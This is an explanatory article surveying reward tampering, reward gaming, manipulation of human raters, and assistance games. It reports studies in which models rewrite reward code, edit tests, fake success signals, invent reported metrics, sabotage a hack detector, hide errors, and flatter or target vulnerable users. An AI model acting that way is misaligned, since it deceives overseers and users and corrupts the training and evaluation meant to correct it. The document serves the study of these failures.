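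The difference between reward tampering and gaming a reward comes from an interpretation that someone adds. The grid's designers said that the two tiles represent the implemented reward function and that they expect the agent not to bypass the user. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* builds this interpretation into the model by giving the implemented reward function its own variable at every time step, alongside a fixed variable for the intended function. The corruption function that Kumar and colleagues added to the MDP similarly requires the modeller to specify the true feedback separately from the feedback the agent receives.

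A record of actions and rewards is therefore not enough to detect tampering. Two auditors may agree about everything an agent did but disagree about whether it tampered, because only one of them counts a certain file as part of the reward function.

### Gaming a reward function

An agent games its reward when it earns unintended reward from a badly specified reward function without altering the reward process. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot whose designers reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, hoping that it will explore. It soon learns to do both by driving in circles. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a recent case from OpenAI. A reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the language models learned to mention them. The language models had not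 interfered with the reward model, which already scored such answers higher.

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, gaming and tampering can end in the same arrangement. Suppose there are no parameter tiles, and the designers have mistakenly fixed both parameters at +1. The agent pushes the rock and the diamond into the goal area and observes a reward of 2, just as the tampering agent does. Here the designers can solve the problem by correcting the sign in their formula. This does not help against the tampering agent, because the user supplies the right formula and the agent avoids it or changes it back. A penalty for tampering does not reliably help either, since a penalty in the original function has no effect once another function has replaced it.

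Reward-input tampering resembles both gaming and other forms of tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* first excludes gaming from tampering but later calls input tampering "a specific variety of gaming", in which false input causes the function to give the wrong reward. As in other gaming, the function is intact, and a better one might detect the false input. But the agent has altered the reward process, which includes the sensors and the path from them to the function. If we reserve "gaming" for cases in which the agent leaves the whole process unchanged, input tampering is not gaming.

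*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the field differently. It uses "reward hacking" as the general term and separates flawed reward signals from learning environments with too few constraints, where an agent can exploit a bug to avoid the challenge. Designers usually respond to a flawed signal by changing what they reward, and to a loose environment by fixing bugs or enforcing rules they had left unstated. The same work calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the constraints together define the task. Tampering is mostly a problem of constraints, but an agent can also get reward through a bug without tampering.

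### Hard cases

Suppose a coding agent repairing a program earns its reward when a file of tests passes. Deleting the failing test would be function tampering, because it changes the implemented reward function in a way the user surely assumed the agent would not. But programmers often have good reason to edit tests. If the test checks for a feature the user wants removed, deleting it doesn't violate the user's assumptions. And if the score comes from a hidden copy of the tests, editing the visible file doesn't affect the reward function, so the agent has at most attempted to tamper.

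An agent that hard-codes answers is gaming the reward rather than tampering with it. It writes a program that looks up the expected outputs in a stored list instead of computing them. The tests are intact and check the program's real output, but they cover too few inputs. This is still gaming if the agent copied the expected outputs from an answer file it should not have opened. Opening the file may be a serious breach of the rules, but it passes information from the reward process to the agent, whereas tampering requires the agent to influence the reward process.

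Researchers also need different methods to detect tampering and gaming. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, checks for edits to the test files and uses hidden tests and language model judges to find other hacks. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little.

Input tampering can resemble gaming. Imagine a cleaning robot that gets reward when its camera shows no mess. It can cover the lens or turn to face a blank wall, and in both cases the picture no longer depends on the state of the floor. By the definition above, covering the lens is input tampering and facing the wall is gaming, but the only difference is that the designers expected the robot to turn around and did not expect it to cover the lens. A known simulation falls between these cases. Rogero describes a mechanical claw that fooled a human observer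 by hovering in front of a ball it was supposed to grasp. The claw made only ordinary movements, but its position made the observer's view misleading.

Self-reports are even harder to classify. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes a model that had to train a small machine-learning system and report its accuracy. The model read the checker's code and saw that it only looked for numbers in the report and for a file that was supposed to contain the trained system. The model then invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. This is input tampering if we say the designers intended the numbers to come from a measurement, and gaming if we say they designed a reward function that accepts any number. Both descriptions are defensible, and under either one the remedy is to have the checker measure the accuracy itself.

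### Tampering by trained systems

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on function tampering by language models. The researchers trained a model from the AI company Anthropic on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming. In an early task it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it access to a file with the code that computed its reward, although no earlier task had rewarded it for editing such code. It rewrote the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent. In 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A comparison model with no training on the gameable tasks never did this in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to game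 the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites this work as evidence that leading AI systems are capable of "weak forms of reward tampering in engineered scenarios". That description seems fair, since the researchers had designed the tasks to encourage gaming and left the reward code accessible.

Anthropic's later study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), used coding tasks from the company's real training. The researchers chose tasks with known loopholes, gave a model information about the loopholes, and let reinforcement learning do the rest. The model learned to use several of them:

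- It ended the program with a signal for success before the tests had run. The scoring program then received false information about the tests, so this is reward-input tampering.
- It added a file that made the testing software report failures as passes. This changes the output of the reward function, so it is function tampering.
- It returned an object that claims to be equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeded.

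The last of these is difficult to classify. If the scoring software as it runs, including its rule for comparing answers, counts as the reward function, then the model tampered with that function by replacing part of it. One could instead call the trick gaming by treating the submitted program as the input and the scoring software as a fixed function that gives this input full marks. But by the same reasoning, every exploit that a submitted program carries out would be gaming, even one that replaces the entire scorer while it runs. This view leaves no room for function tampering as a separate category, and neither does the plain Markov decision process.

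According to Rogero, Anthropic found that a model that learned to hack its rewards also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. In one test, the model tried about 12 per cent of the time to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking. Developers could use such a tool to decide what to reward next, so a model that weakens it may be influencing its own future feedback.

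The models in these two studies had help from their researchers, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports similar behaviour in models that other companies had built for general use. METR tests what AI systems can do, and most of its examples come from OpenAI's model o3. In one task, o3 replaced the program meant to evaluate its solution with one that always reported success, which is function tampering. In another, it had to write fast code for a graphics processor. Its submission searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the work to finish. Taking the answer is gaming, but the same submission also involved input tampering, because switching off that step meant the measured time no longer depended on the real time.

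METR found such behaviour in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on a broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on AI research tasks. It occurred in every run of one research task. In the research tasks, the model could see the whole scoring function, which may have given it the idea of bypassing the function and made that easier to do. METR notes that the research tasks may also have been harder, and that it ran them with different supporting software.

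Misunderstanding the task does not explain all of these cases. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics task followed the user's intentions, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On a different task, METR added various instructions to the prompt and ran 20 attempts with each version. o3 planned a hack in 80 per cent of attempts with the original prompt, 80 per cent when told "Please do not cheat", and 95 per cent when asked to use only methods the designers probably intended. With so few attempts, the differences may be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

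METR's evaluations do not give the model any reward, so o3 tampered with only a score. METR treats this as evidence that the model had learned during training to cheat for higher reward. That is still compatible with Turner's view that training produces habits rather than a desire for reward. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research tested this more directly. They trained o3 to hold certain assumptions about what people and an automatic grader preferred, then tested what it did when the two conflicted. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. For this model, at least, training seems to have produced something closer to an aim than a collection of habits.

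### How much of the cheating is tampering?

Published rates of reward hacking usually combine tampering and gaming. Thaman tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts, and found exploits in 0 to 13.9 per cent of runs, depending on the model. One of his six categories of exploit is tampering with the evaluation. The others include reading leaked answers, tailoring a solution to the visible tests and skipping required steps, so the totals do not show how often models tampered. Of two models with the same initial training, the one that developers had refined mainly by reinforcement learning used exploits in 13.9 per cent of runs and the other in 0.6 per cent. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference. When Thaman removed opportunities for exploits, for example by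 taking away access to a folder of hidden answers, exploits fell by about 88 per cent and success at the tasks did not fall.

Looking up answers can be very common even where no model alters the scorer. Rogero mentions an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The auditing model judged that 63 per cent of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known solution. If this counts as cheating, it is gaming rather than tampering.

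How evaluators treat such cases can determine what they conclude about a model. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same supporting software.

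| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range of reliable measurement |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. In the examples it gives, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests, and extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both actions gave the model information without changing how the scorer worked, so they are not reward tampering as defined here. They still made the score nearly useless as a measure of the model's ability.

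Gathering information about a scorer can also be preparation for tampering with it. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

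Kumar and colleagues expected the danger to grow as agents become more capable. The evidence Rogero collected is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Two of the comparisons found that they generally do, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third found the opposite. The evidence is clearer that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

### Agents that rewrite their own scoring

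Some recent systems improve themselves by repeatedly rewriting their harness, the software that runs a language model, gives it tools, and scores and records its results. They test each new version and keep the ones that do well. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched the published records of four such systems and one automated research system for improper changes. In one example, two lines of a long, mostly harmless edit replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves it. The evaluation still works, but the system uses the saved number to choose which version to keep, so the edit is in effect wireheading.

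A language model that served as auditor found at least one improper change in 18.3 per cent of the steps in the least affected system and 84.6 per cent in the most affected. Two things make these figures hard to interpret. The category is much broader than reward tampering, since it includes missing components, unauthorised access and results credited to the wrong source. The auditor also makes mistakes. In a test with planted examples, it found about 75 per cent of the improper edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones. If it made errors at that rate on a step with ten independent harmless edits, it would raise at least one false alarm almost half the time. (Real harmless edits may be easier to recognise than the planted ones, which Wang and colleagues designed as close counterparts of improper edits.)

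In the two systems with the longest runs, flagged changes from the first ten steps were still present after 80 to 100 steps, and the final best versions contained an average of 5.2 and 3.5 of them. Selection by score would produce this pattern if the changes raised the score. However, Wang and colleagues counted changes whether or not they benefited the system, so some may have survived only because they came along with useful ones.

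## Manipulation of the people who give feedback

A language model that learns from human ratings can affect its raters' judgement with every answer, because it writes the text they read, even though it usually can't reach the computer that stores its scores. Often it should affect their judgement. If a rater marks down a correct proof because she misread it, she should change her mind when the model explains the step she missed. We therefore need a definition that separates manipulation from other influence, and researchers have proposed several conflicting ones.

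### Persuasion and manipulation as a capability

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) groups persuasion and manipulation as one of nine dangerous capabilities that it recommends developers test for. A model with this capability is good at shaping people's beliefs, even towards untrue ones, and at promoting particular narratives. It can also convince people to do things they would not otherwise do, including unethical things. Deception is listed separately and covers skills such as predicting how a person will react to a lie and keeping track of what to withhold. Separate alignment evaluations test whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully.

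This definition does not distinguish persuasion from manipulation. A model has the capability whether it gets smokers to quit with accurate statistics or frightens them into quitting with invented figures. That is reasonable in a test of capability, because someone could misuse the skill in both cases, but the results don't measure how often a model manipulates anyone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has the same limitation. It counts any significant shift in the opinions of people or other AI models as successful persuasion and manipulation, so a sound argument would count as a success. It reports success rates between 82.2 and 98.8 per cent for six recent models.

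The best measurements of how well AI persuades people come from Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, they compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

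The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Giving people a lot of information can be honest, but a rater with three minutes can't check twenty claims. These experiments show that the systems can persuade people, but not that they have an incentive to, because the researchers set them to persuade. A study by Sabour and colleagues, cited in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), has the same limitation. Its conversational agents steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without instructions about tactics, but the experimenters had given them the hidden objective.

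### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, focus on manipulation that the designers did not intend. They do not settle on one definition. Instead, they identify four properties that definitions of manipulation draw on:

- incentive: influencing the person increases the reward the system receives in training;
- intent: we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective;
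- covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences;
- harm: the influence leaves the person worse off than they would have been without it.

As with tampering, an incentive to manipulate people is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to do so. For example, a language model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating the novels in its training data. Carroll and colleagues still expect incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

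Intent distinguishes systematic manipulation from an accident, such as a single manipulative message that a system tries while exploring. It does not require a humanlike mind. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, or on how much of it a definition of manipulation should require.

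Covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. According to Carroll and colleagues, a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. It is less clear what a manipulated person has to be unaware of. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. If a shop's chatbot invents a shortage to hurry a customer who knows that it wants to sell her something, only its method is hidden, so this definition would not count the lie as manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

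To judge harm, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the choice of comparison involves values. If a recommender system makes its users more left-wing, we could compare their new views with their earlier ones, or with the views they would have reached with a different recommender. Some apparent manipulation also looks beneficial. Many more people register as organ donors when registration is the default, largely because changing a default takes effort. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid these questions, but it would include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises, even though such a program is supposed to change what its students believe.

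Manipulation can be defined as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. This definition requires neither intent nor harm, which suits the study of feedback because a distorted rating misdirects training just as much when the distortion is accidental.

### Persuasion, deception and sycophancy

Honest persuasion gives people reasons that they can examine. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets are a hard case, and Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar one. A smoker may learn nothing new from the pictures, which work through fear, so they seem to bypass reasoning. Yet they are not clearly manipulative. One explanation is that the fear fits the danger and helps the smoker give due weight to a fact she already knew.

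To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something you believe is false. Carroll and colleagues classify deception as a special case of manipulation, since one can also manipulate people without giving them false beliefs. They give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. If the speaker wants you to conclude that your flight is dangerous but does not believe it is, this is deception. If the speaker only wants to scare you, it may be manipulation without deception. Fact-checking would not detect either, because the statements are true in both cases.

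Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear, such as by confirming what they already believe. It can earn a high rating without changing the rater's mind, but it can also influence what the rater does. For example, a user might tell a chatbot therapist that he badly wants to take drugs again. If the chatbot encourages him, it is agreeing with a wish he already had, and its agreement may determine what he does next. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behaviour in an experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They call it "targeted manipulation" in a table and "extreme sycophancy" in the text, and both labels seem right.

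### Three ways to change a rating

An agent can raise its rating by changing what the rater sees, how she judges it, or what she wants. Correcting the rating would require something different in each case.

| What the agent changes | Example | What would correct the rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the rater sees | An assistant reports a booking that failed as a success | Showing her the error message |
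| How she judges | An answer supports a false claim with invented statistics in a confident tone | More time, or a more expert rater |
| What she wants | An assistant gets her hooked on addictive games and then supplies them | No further fact or expertise |

In the last row, the user sincerely prefers the games, so someone has to decide whether her earlier or later preferences count. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what they want, for example how much time to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. They add that a platform's interests may conflict with the answers.

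These routes partly match the kinds of reward tampering. If we think of the rater as the reward function, hiding an error from her resembles reward-input tampering, and changing her standards or preferences resembles reward function tampering. Flattering a rater who already enjoys flattery resembles gaming, since it exploits a weakness in the function without changing it.

Changing what people want usually takes longer than the other two. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a recommender can't make anyone addicted in a single step. Most experiments so far therefore concern what raters see and how they judge. (Whether a cooperative robot would still alter what the human sees or wants is a separate question.)

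### Raters who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of the first route. A sequence of events s has a true return G(s), but the rater sees only an observation o(s), such as a log file. From this she forms a belief B(s′ | o(s)), which is the probability she gives to each sequence s′ that might have produced the observation. Her estimate of the return is the average

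G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′).

She compares records according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using these estimates as the scores. If the engineers assume that she sees everything, their reward model learns G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G, and training favours the policy with the highest expected G_obs.

The rater overestimates a sequence by max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates it by max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures relative to a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

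- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its expected G_obs are both higher than the reference policy's.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its expected true return are both lower than the reference policy's.

They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever training picks a policy that isn't truly best and the truly best policy isn't optimal by the rater's estimates. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

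In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 to the user, and can then try to install a program called CUDA. Success adds 10, and a failure with an error message in the log subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 because the user dislikes it when the agent hides failures. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. If the log mentions only the drivers, the user thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failure.

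| After installing the drivers | True expected return | Expected return by the user's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

A hidden failure has a true return of −5, but the user averages this with the 1 she would assign to an agent that had stopped, and so estimates −2. She gives −4 to a failure with a visible error message, so hiding errors looks better than showing them, although it is worse. She overestimates the return by 3 points in half of all cases, so her average overestimation is 1.5, compared with 0 for the honest policy. The agent would stop gaining from hiding errors only if she became more than five-sixths (about 83 per cent) sure that a log without CUDA meant a hidden failure.

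In the example of overjustification, an agent can try to install NumPy, an add-on for Python. By default, the log records only errors, so an empty log may mean that NumPy is installed or that the agent never tried. The agent can turn on a long, detailed log, which the user doesn't want to read. Counting from the point where Python is installed, a successful installation of NumPy is worth 5 with the default log and 4 with the long one, and a failure is worth −1. The installation again works half the time.

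| After installing Python | True expected return | Estimate if she thinks silence means success 10% of the time | Estimate if she thinks so 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy, log errors only | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy, write the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the sceptical user, the agent writes the long log, giving up 0.5 of true return to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting reporting on last week and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. With the trusting user, the agent does best by not installing NumPy. This is deceptive inflation, and it also meets the definition of overjustification, since the user never underestimates an agent that did nothing. The user can't solve the problem just by becoming more suspicious or more trusting, because each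 attitude gives the agent an incentive to make a different mistake.

To test whether engineers could correct for what the user does not see, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with a version that knew the user's beliefs exactly, in four settings of these two examples. Ordinary training never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three settings, though the researchers thought one of these successes was luck. In the fourth, the CUDA case above, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the ratings contain no information about which the user prefers.

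The result requires only training that favours whatever looks best, not an intention to deceive. It leaves out some opportunities for deception, such as a chatbot falsely telling its user that the installation worked, because the observations in this setting depend only on the state of the world.

### More convincing but not more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model with RLHF makes real people worse at judging its answers. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for reward learning from human ratings. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the questions, they tried a reward model made for the task and a general one based on people's preferences between chatbots.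 For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

They then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model had produced each output. Training raised their approval in every setting but barely raised the share of correct outputs.

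| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics that the raters found convincing, and it contradicted itself less often than before training. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that raters wrote. On one problem, its program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent. The rater's own tests exposed errors in the untrained model's program but not in the trained model's.

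Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, object that the training was unrealistic. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained, so the model had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The reward models never saw the passages, so the reward could not depend on whether an answer was correct, and the model could improve only by sounding right. In the programming task, the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

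When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. In the original set-up it stayed near 50 per cent. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. With the newer model, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy even when they cut the passages again, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, though the original paper doesn't mention it.

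The human study still shows that a model trained this way can mislead people and make them worse at spotting its mistakes. But it is weak evidence that ordinary training on ratings has this effect when the model and its judge have the facts they need. In the faulty set-up, the judge sees the argument but none of the evidence, which resembles an extreme case of the problem Lang and colleagues describe. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider ratings from users a clearer danger than ratings from paid annotators.

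### Training on users' ratings

Williams and colleagues studied what happens when a company trains a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose developers had already trained it to be safe. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, another language model supplied their ratings, and a learning algorithm adjusted the chatbot towards the conversations that users liked. There were four kinds of conversation:

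- In therapy conversations, users with a strong wish to do something harmful liked being encouraged.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user could not see this and disliked hearing about errors.
- In advice conversations, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave higher ratings after doing it and enjoying it.
- In political conversations, users liked hearing their own opinions.

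Harmful behaviour appeared in all four set-ups within a few rounds. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. The advice chatbot left out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. In this set-up, which the researchers call unrealistic, the model gained by changing what the user did and felt before the next rating. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

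Most people in therapy would not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The model saw a short description of each user that suggested either a gullible, dependent person or an independent one. The most worrying result is that even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target gameable users when something other than gullibility distinguished the two groups. A model that encouraged harmful behaviour in everyone would have lost reward with the other 98 per cent, so training favoured one that could tell the groups apart.

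The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed in data from standard safety training, up to 75 per cent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In therapy and political conversations, the chatbot learned to be harmful from borderline cases that the filter let through. In booking conversations, it stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned instead to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

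Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no change after the harmful training, and they detected none when only 2 per cent of users were gameable. This makes sense if the model misbehaves only when it recognises a certain kind of person, because a general test rarely includes such people.

When the researchers let the model write out private reasoning before it answered, the reasoning sometimes described deceiving users, but almost always described the model as acting for their good. This reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer, so it cannot settle whether the model intended to manipulate users, a question that Carroll and colleagues raise.

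All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed their ratings to be exploitable. The experiment therefore shows how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how many real people give them. The targeting also requires information about the rater. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about the people rating it.

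### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

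OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder reports that several adjustments combined to cause the problem, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made it worse. This is a company's explanation of its own mistake, and because several things changed at once, we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed. But the effect was in the same direction as the one Williams and colleagues had found in simulation a few months earlier. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model singled out vulnerable users.

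OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users rated the new version well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. User approval thus served as both feedback and evaluation, which Kumar and colleagues keep separate, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to pass the evaluation.

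## How cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works

CIRL takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL starts from someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour would maximise, which reverses the usual problem of finding behaviour that earns a high reward. If a commuter walks past two bus stops every morning to board at a third, an IRL program might infer that she cares a lot about getting a seat. Other reward functions fit the same behaviour (she may simply like walking), so the program needs a way to choose among them or assign each a probability. It also assumes that she acts optimally or nearly optimally.

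Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in having a robot learn its goal by watching people, inferring what they want and acting on the result. The first is that the robot would adopt the human's reward function as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning will learn that she wants coffee, but it should try to get coffee for her, not for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the human's reward, which it gets better at as it learns what she wants.

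The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were learning from her. But someone who makes coffee as fast as she can is not teaching very well. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and a good learner would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. IRL allows none of this because the human only demonstrates the task while the robot watches.

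### The definition of the game

The human and the robot in a CIRL game share a goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the big difference between them is what they know. Later writers usually call these games assistance games.

Formally, the game consists of (S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ):

- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
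- T, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and both players' actions;
- Θ, the set of possible values of the reward parameter θ, which fixes what the human wants;
- r, the reward function, which assigns a number r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) to a state and a pair of actions, given θ;
- P₀, the probabilities of the possible combinations of starting state and θ;
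- γ, the discount factor.

Compared with an ordinary Markov decision process, the new elements are the second player and θ. The game proceeds as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a value of θ according to P₀. The human observes θ and the robot does not, but both know P₀.
2. Both players observe the present state, and each chooses an action.
3. The state, the two actions and θ determine a reward, which counts equally for both players.
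4. Each player sees what the other did, the world moves to a new state, and the game returns to step 2.

θ never changes during the game. The robot's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far, but rewards are not among its inputs. Although the definition has both players "receive" the reward, no number arrives at the robot. (If the robot could see its payoff, it could often work out θ from it.) In the terms that Kumar and colleagues use, r serves only as evaluation, and the feedback consists of what the human does.

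A thumbs-up is therefore just one of the actions in A_H. It may be strong evidence about θ, but it adds nothing to the robot's reward unless the human values pressing the button. The argument that manipulation no longer benefits the robot starts from this fact.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a human and a robot who make office supplies. Each acts once, and the human goes first. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

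Let m be the average value of θ according to the robot's belief. Then 90 paperclips are worth 90m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), and 50 of each are worth 50. The robot should make only paperclips if m is above 5/9, only staples if m is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

Suppose the human acts as if she were alone. She makes two paperclips if θ is above one half and two staples if it is below. At exactly one half, all her options are worth the same, and we can assume she makes one of each. When the robot sees two staples, it learns that θ lies between 0 and 1/2. The average value of θ is then 1/4, so the robot makes 90 staples. If it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is one half and makes 50 of each.

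Now suppose θ is 0.49. If the human acted as if she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would add 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

To find out exactly when she should do this, we can compare the totals:

- two staples lead to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ);
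- one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51;
- two paperclips lead to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ.

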